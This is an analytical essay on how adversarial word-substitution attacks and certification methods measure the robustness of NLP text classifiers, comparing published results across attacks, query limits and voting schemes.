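The growth-bound papers of 2025 and 2026 both describe their headline results as "certified robust accuracy", but the figures are accuracies under particle swarm optimisation attacks, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* reports 84.3% on IMDB, and *S-GBT* reports 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers.

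The papers' tables rule out the other reading, because the bidirectional LSTM that scores 84.3% under particle swarm scores only 76.8% under PWWS. If a proof covered 84.3% of the reviews, PWWS could not have pushed the score below that, unless it used words the proof didn't cover. The 90.7% figure also excludes texts the classifier got wrong before the attack, and including them lowers it to about 57.4%.

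Growth bounds could in principle certify a text. Let $F^i$ be the $i$-th output, $\delta_j$ the change in the $j$-th input number, and $M_{ij}$ a limit on how steeply $F^i$ can rise or fall with that number anywhere in the permitted region. Then

$$|F^i(x') - F^i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j|.$$

If the true class leads a rival by more than the total change the bound allows in their two scores, no permitted substitution can put the rival ahead. Counting the texts that pass this test against every rival would give a certified accuracy, but neither paper's main results include this count. In both papers, the LSTM bound also covers only the last cell in each direction, and a proof about a whole text would have to carry the bounds through all the earlier cells.

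The later paper adds a term for curvature, with $T_{ijk}$ as a limit on the second derivatives:

$$|F^i(x') - F^i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk} |\delta_j| |\delta_k|.$$

The paper says that this gives tighter certified robustness. As written, it can't, because the extra term is never negative and the shorter inequality already holds with the same $M$. Take the two-number classifier from the discussion of gradients and the far word at $(3, 0)$. Between the original word and this one, the slope in $v_1$ never exceeds 4 in size, so the output can change by at most 12. The curvature term adds 9 and raises the limit to 21. (The actual change is −3.)

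A second-order bound can be tighter if it uses the slope at the original text instead of the largest slope anywhere. Penalising curvature in training may still make a classifier harder to attack, regardless of what the bound proves. But the evidence for that is accuracy under attack, so it depends on which attacks were used.

### One sentence with a known worst case

An exhaustive search closes the gap entirely if the text is short enough. Liu and colleagues picked one SST-2 sentence at random, a favourable remark about a film that "works on several levels", and scored every altered version with BERT. Three substitutes for each of the sentence's 27 words would give about $10^{16}$ versions, so most of the words must have had fewer substitutes or none.

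On this sentence, local search tried only a small part of the space. It still changed the label, as exhaustive search did, and its score was close to the highest in the whole space.

Liu and colleagues also calculated that their theorem guarantees a score close to 0.5 for this sentence. They concluded that local search would almost surely succeed, although the label changes only above 0.5. One sentence is not enough to estimate how often local search misses the worst case. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence on how far searches fall short, because they searched 200 film-review sentences exhaustively, but they did not test local search.

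### How the choice of attack can reverse a ranking

Dong and colleagues' results on IMDB show that attacks don't overestimate every defence by the same amount, which can make the rankings wrong. "First-order training" in the table means training on swaps that the gradient estimate selects, as in HotFlip. "Bounded shifts" means training on word vectors moved a limited distance in a harmful direction.

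| Defence | CNN, genetic | CNN, PWWS | LSTM, genetic | LSTM, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Bounded shifts | 36.7% | 46.2% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| First-order training | 51.2% | 74.1% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 69.5% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| ASCC | 78.2% | 76.2% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

On the CNN, training with interval bounds scores 23.8 points higher than first-order training under the genetic algorithm, but 4.6 points lower under PWWS. A researcher who tested only with PWWS would therefore wrongly recommend first-order training.

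Only the genetic algorithm had the language-model filter, so it chose from a smaller set of substitutes than PWWS. It still broke far more reviews when attacking the CNN with first-order training. Every adversarial example it found was also available to PWWS, so that CNN's worst-case accuracy is at most 51.2% in either search space. Its accuracy under PWWS was 74.1%, so PWWS missed an existing adversarial example for at least 22.9% of the reviews, ignoring any difference between the samples.

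On the filtered set, first-order training and interval bounds can be ranked, assuming that the interval-bound CNN is the one with the 2019 certificate, because its worst-case accuracy is then at least 74.2%. Without the filter, the figures give only upper limits on worst-case accuracy, 51.2% for first-order training and 69.5% for interval bounds, which are not enough to rank them. ASCC has the highest figures in every column but no certificate, so a better search might still reduce its accuracy below that of interval bounds.

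It is less clear why PWWS did so badly against one CNN. First-order training uses swaps that look harmful according to the gradient at the original text, so it may have made the network stable against single swaps but not against combinations. That would weaken PWWS, which chooses its swaps by testing them one at a time. This explanation doesn't fit the LSTM, against which PWWS was the more damaging attack.

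The choice of attack can also mislead developers who are tuning a single defence. Dong and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the weight that pushes ASCC's mixtures towards real words, on the IMDB CNN. When they raised it from 10 to 15, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 78.3% under PWWS but fell from 78.2% to 76.1% under the genetic algorithm. These differences are small for a test on 1,000 reviews. With $\alpha = 0$, accuracy was 75.1% under the genetic algorithm and 61.6% under PWWS. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 10 therefore added about three points under the genetic algorithm and fourteen under PWWS, so a developer who tested with the genetic algorithm alone would miss most of the improvement under PWWS.

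A sensible precaution is to combine the results of several attacks, as Ivgi and Berant do, since this can only lower the upper bound.

### Limits on queries

Even a strong search looks weak if it has to stop early. Li and colleagues allow each attack at most

$$Q_{\max} = K_{\max} \times L$$

queries, where $K_{\max}$ is the largest permitted number of substitutes per word (50 in their tests) and $L$ is the length of the text. For an average AG's News item of 44 words, the limit is 2,200 queries. For an average IMDB review of 208 words, it is 10,400.

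They chose this formula to suit greedy attacks, which replace each word at most once and so try about $K \times L$ substitutes in total. Their greedy attacks rarely came near the limit. TextFooler averaged 317 queries per news item against undefended BERT, and the highest average for any defence on AG's News was 662. (The fit is not perfect. If all 44 words really had 50 substitutes, PWWS would need 2,245 queries before its first swap and would run out of queries without changing a word.)

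Population searches did much worse. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues found the genetic algorithm and particle swarm slow and ineffective under the limit, and left them out of the benchmark. Both can need more queries than the limit allows. A genetic algorithm with 60 texts and 40 rounds, as in the tests of interval bounds, scores about 2,400 texts unless it succeeds early, which is over the limit for the average news item. In Liu and colleagues' tests on IMDB with BERT, particle swarm averaged 5,375 queries on reviews of at most 100 words, while the limit for a 100-word review would be 5,000.

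For local search, the effect of the query limit depends on how many substitutes satisfy the constraints. Each step swaps one word and takes about as many queries as there are substitutes in the whole text. The limit allows one step if every word has the full 50 substitutes, five if the average is 10, and about sixteen if it is three. The limit and the number of queries per step both grow in proportion to the length of the text, so a long review gets no more steps than a short sentence, although it usually needs more swaps.

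A tight limit would also keep local search from revising its substitutions, the feature that sets it apart, because the earliest useful revision comes in the third step. The benchmark's limit therefore suits one-pass attacks such as PWWS and could make local search look worse than it is, particularly on reviews. The limit would hardly matter on short texts with small substitution sets. Local search averaged only 173 queries on AG's News with WordNet substitutes and the word-based CNN.

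Some limit on an attack's queries is reasonable because a company can charge for queries, restrict them or notice thousands of nearly identical texts from one customer. Li and colleagues add that a benchmark has to finish in a reasonable time. For example, RanMASK classifies 100 masked copies of a news item for every query, so an attack that averages 583 queries per item requires the underlying network to process an average of 58,300 copies.

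Their other, much weaker argument is that unlimited queries are unfair to defenders, because almost no model stays accurate under very many queries. If an attack would have succeeded with more queries, the adversarial example already existed and the limit only kept the test from finding it. Spammers who train their own copy of a filter can query it as often as they like, and so can developers who want to know where their model fails.

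The two sides are measuring different things. A query-limited test estimates what a particular attacker could do to a particular service, so the limit should come from that service. An estimate of worst-case accuracy needs as many queries as the tester can run. A single figure at $K \times L$ queries serves neither purpose very well. Plotting accuracy against the number of queries would serve both, and would show whether a defence stops attacks or only delays them.

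Certified accuracy avoids this problem because calculating it doesn't require a search for adversarial examples. For the interval-bound CNN, calculating the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic algorithm took over three hours on the same reviews.

### Averaged outputs and votes

SAFER and RanMASK can either average the network's outputs over their altered copies of a text, or count the predicted class of each copy as one vote and report each class's share of the votes. Li and colleagues tested both versions on AG's News. The percentage after the name RanMASK is the share of words it hides.

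| Defence | Unaltered texts | TextFooler, averaged outputs | TextFooler, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Voting raised SAFER's accuracy under attack by 46.8 points and didn't change its accuracy on unaltered texts. Under TextFooler, it also moved SAFER from far below to far above FreeLB++, which had 51.5% accuracy and was the best defence in the benchmark with averaged outputs.

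In an invented example, a two-class system makes 100 copies of a review, and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.95 on each. Each of four word swaps lowers that probability by 0.12. If the system averages the probabilities, the attacker sees 0.95, 0.83, 0.71, 0.59 and finally 0.47, when the label changes. If the copies vote, the attacker sees 100% for the true class until the fourth swap, when it falls to 0%. The same four swaps fool both systems, but under voting the first three appear to have no effect.

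TextFooler skips a word if no substitute lowers the score, so it would discard all of these swaps. Local search would stop at the first step, since no single change improves on the original text. PWWS would compute a drop of zero for every word and would have no basis for ranking them. In its original form it would still replace the words, because it has no rule for skipping useless swaps, but the score would not help it choose the substitutes. On a flat score like this, PWWS could do better than local search, even though it is the cruder attack.

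The table supports this account. The gain from voting is about 47 points when the copies differ little from the original text and nearly always agree. RanMASK with 90% of the words hidden produces copies that disagree much more, so the share of votes still changes as the attack progresses, and the gain is only 10 points. This difference would have no obvious explanation if voting itself made the classifier much more robust.

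Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They expect voting to help in practice but recommend averaged outputs for comparing defences, because the literature had no effective attack on voting systems. (Their table also has a column for TextBugger, but several of its numbers match their main results for BERT-Attack instead, so only the TextFooler figures are safe to use.)

The extra accuracy is real against an attacker who can only use the finished system's probabilities. Hiding information is a legitimate way to protect a service, and many services return only a label anyway. But hiding outputs doesn't change which texts fool the classifier, so it doesn't improve worst-case accuracy. Attackers who use only labels don't need the missing probabilities. Attackers with a copy of the underlying network don't need them either, because they can search using its averaged outputs and then submit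 the result to the voting system.

This last attack would be a good test of what the 78.6% reflects. If most of the texts that fool the averaged version of SAFER also fool the voting version, the figure mainly reflects a search with too little information to guide it. If they don't, voting has improved the classifier's decisions. The result isn't obvious, because the two versions are different classifiers.

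A proof of robustness holds regardless of what the attacker can read from the model. Ye and colleagues proved SAFER robust on most IMDB reviews, but only against attacks that use a known substitution set. In the AG's News test, the defence did not know the attacker's set, so such a proof would not necessarily cover the attacker's words.

### Training on the results of a stronger search

Developers also use attacks to produce training texts, and the measured benefit again depends on which attack is used to test the retrained classifier. Liu and colleagues retrained an IMDB classifier on reviews altered by PWWS or by local search, then attacked it with both. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better for the classifier.

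| Attack in the test | Before retraining | After training on PWWS texts | After training on local search texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 82.84% | 75.44% | 74.16% |
| Local search | 85.62% | 80.17% | 78.16% |

Texts from local search protected better against both attacks than texts from PWWS. They lowered the success rate of PWWS by 8.68 percentage points, compared with 7.40, and that of local search by 7.46 points, compared with 5.45.

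However, the evidence for their advantage is weak. The results for the two kinds of training text differ by only 1.3 points in one row and 2.0 in the other, and training the same network twice might produce differences that large.

A developer who trained a classifier on PWWS texts and tested it only with PWWS would report an improvement of 7.40 points. When tested with local search, the same classifier improved by 5.45 points, about a quarter less. Part of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the attack used in training, which is a reason to test with a different and preferably stronger search.

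Neither kind of training made the classifier robust, since both attacks still succeeded on about three quarters or more of the reviews. In a similar experiment on SST-2, Liu and colleagues added 553 altered sentences, equal to 8% of the training set, generated by either local search or particle swarm. Even with a good search method, a few hundred examples cover very little of the search space, and no attack's success rate fell by more than 3.18 points.
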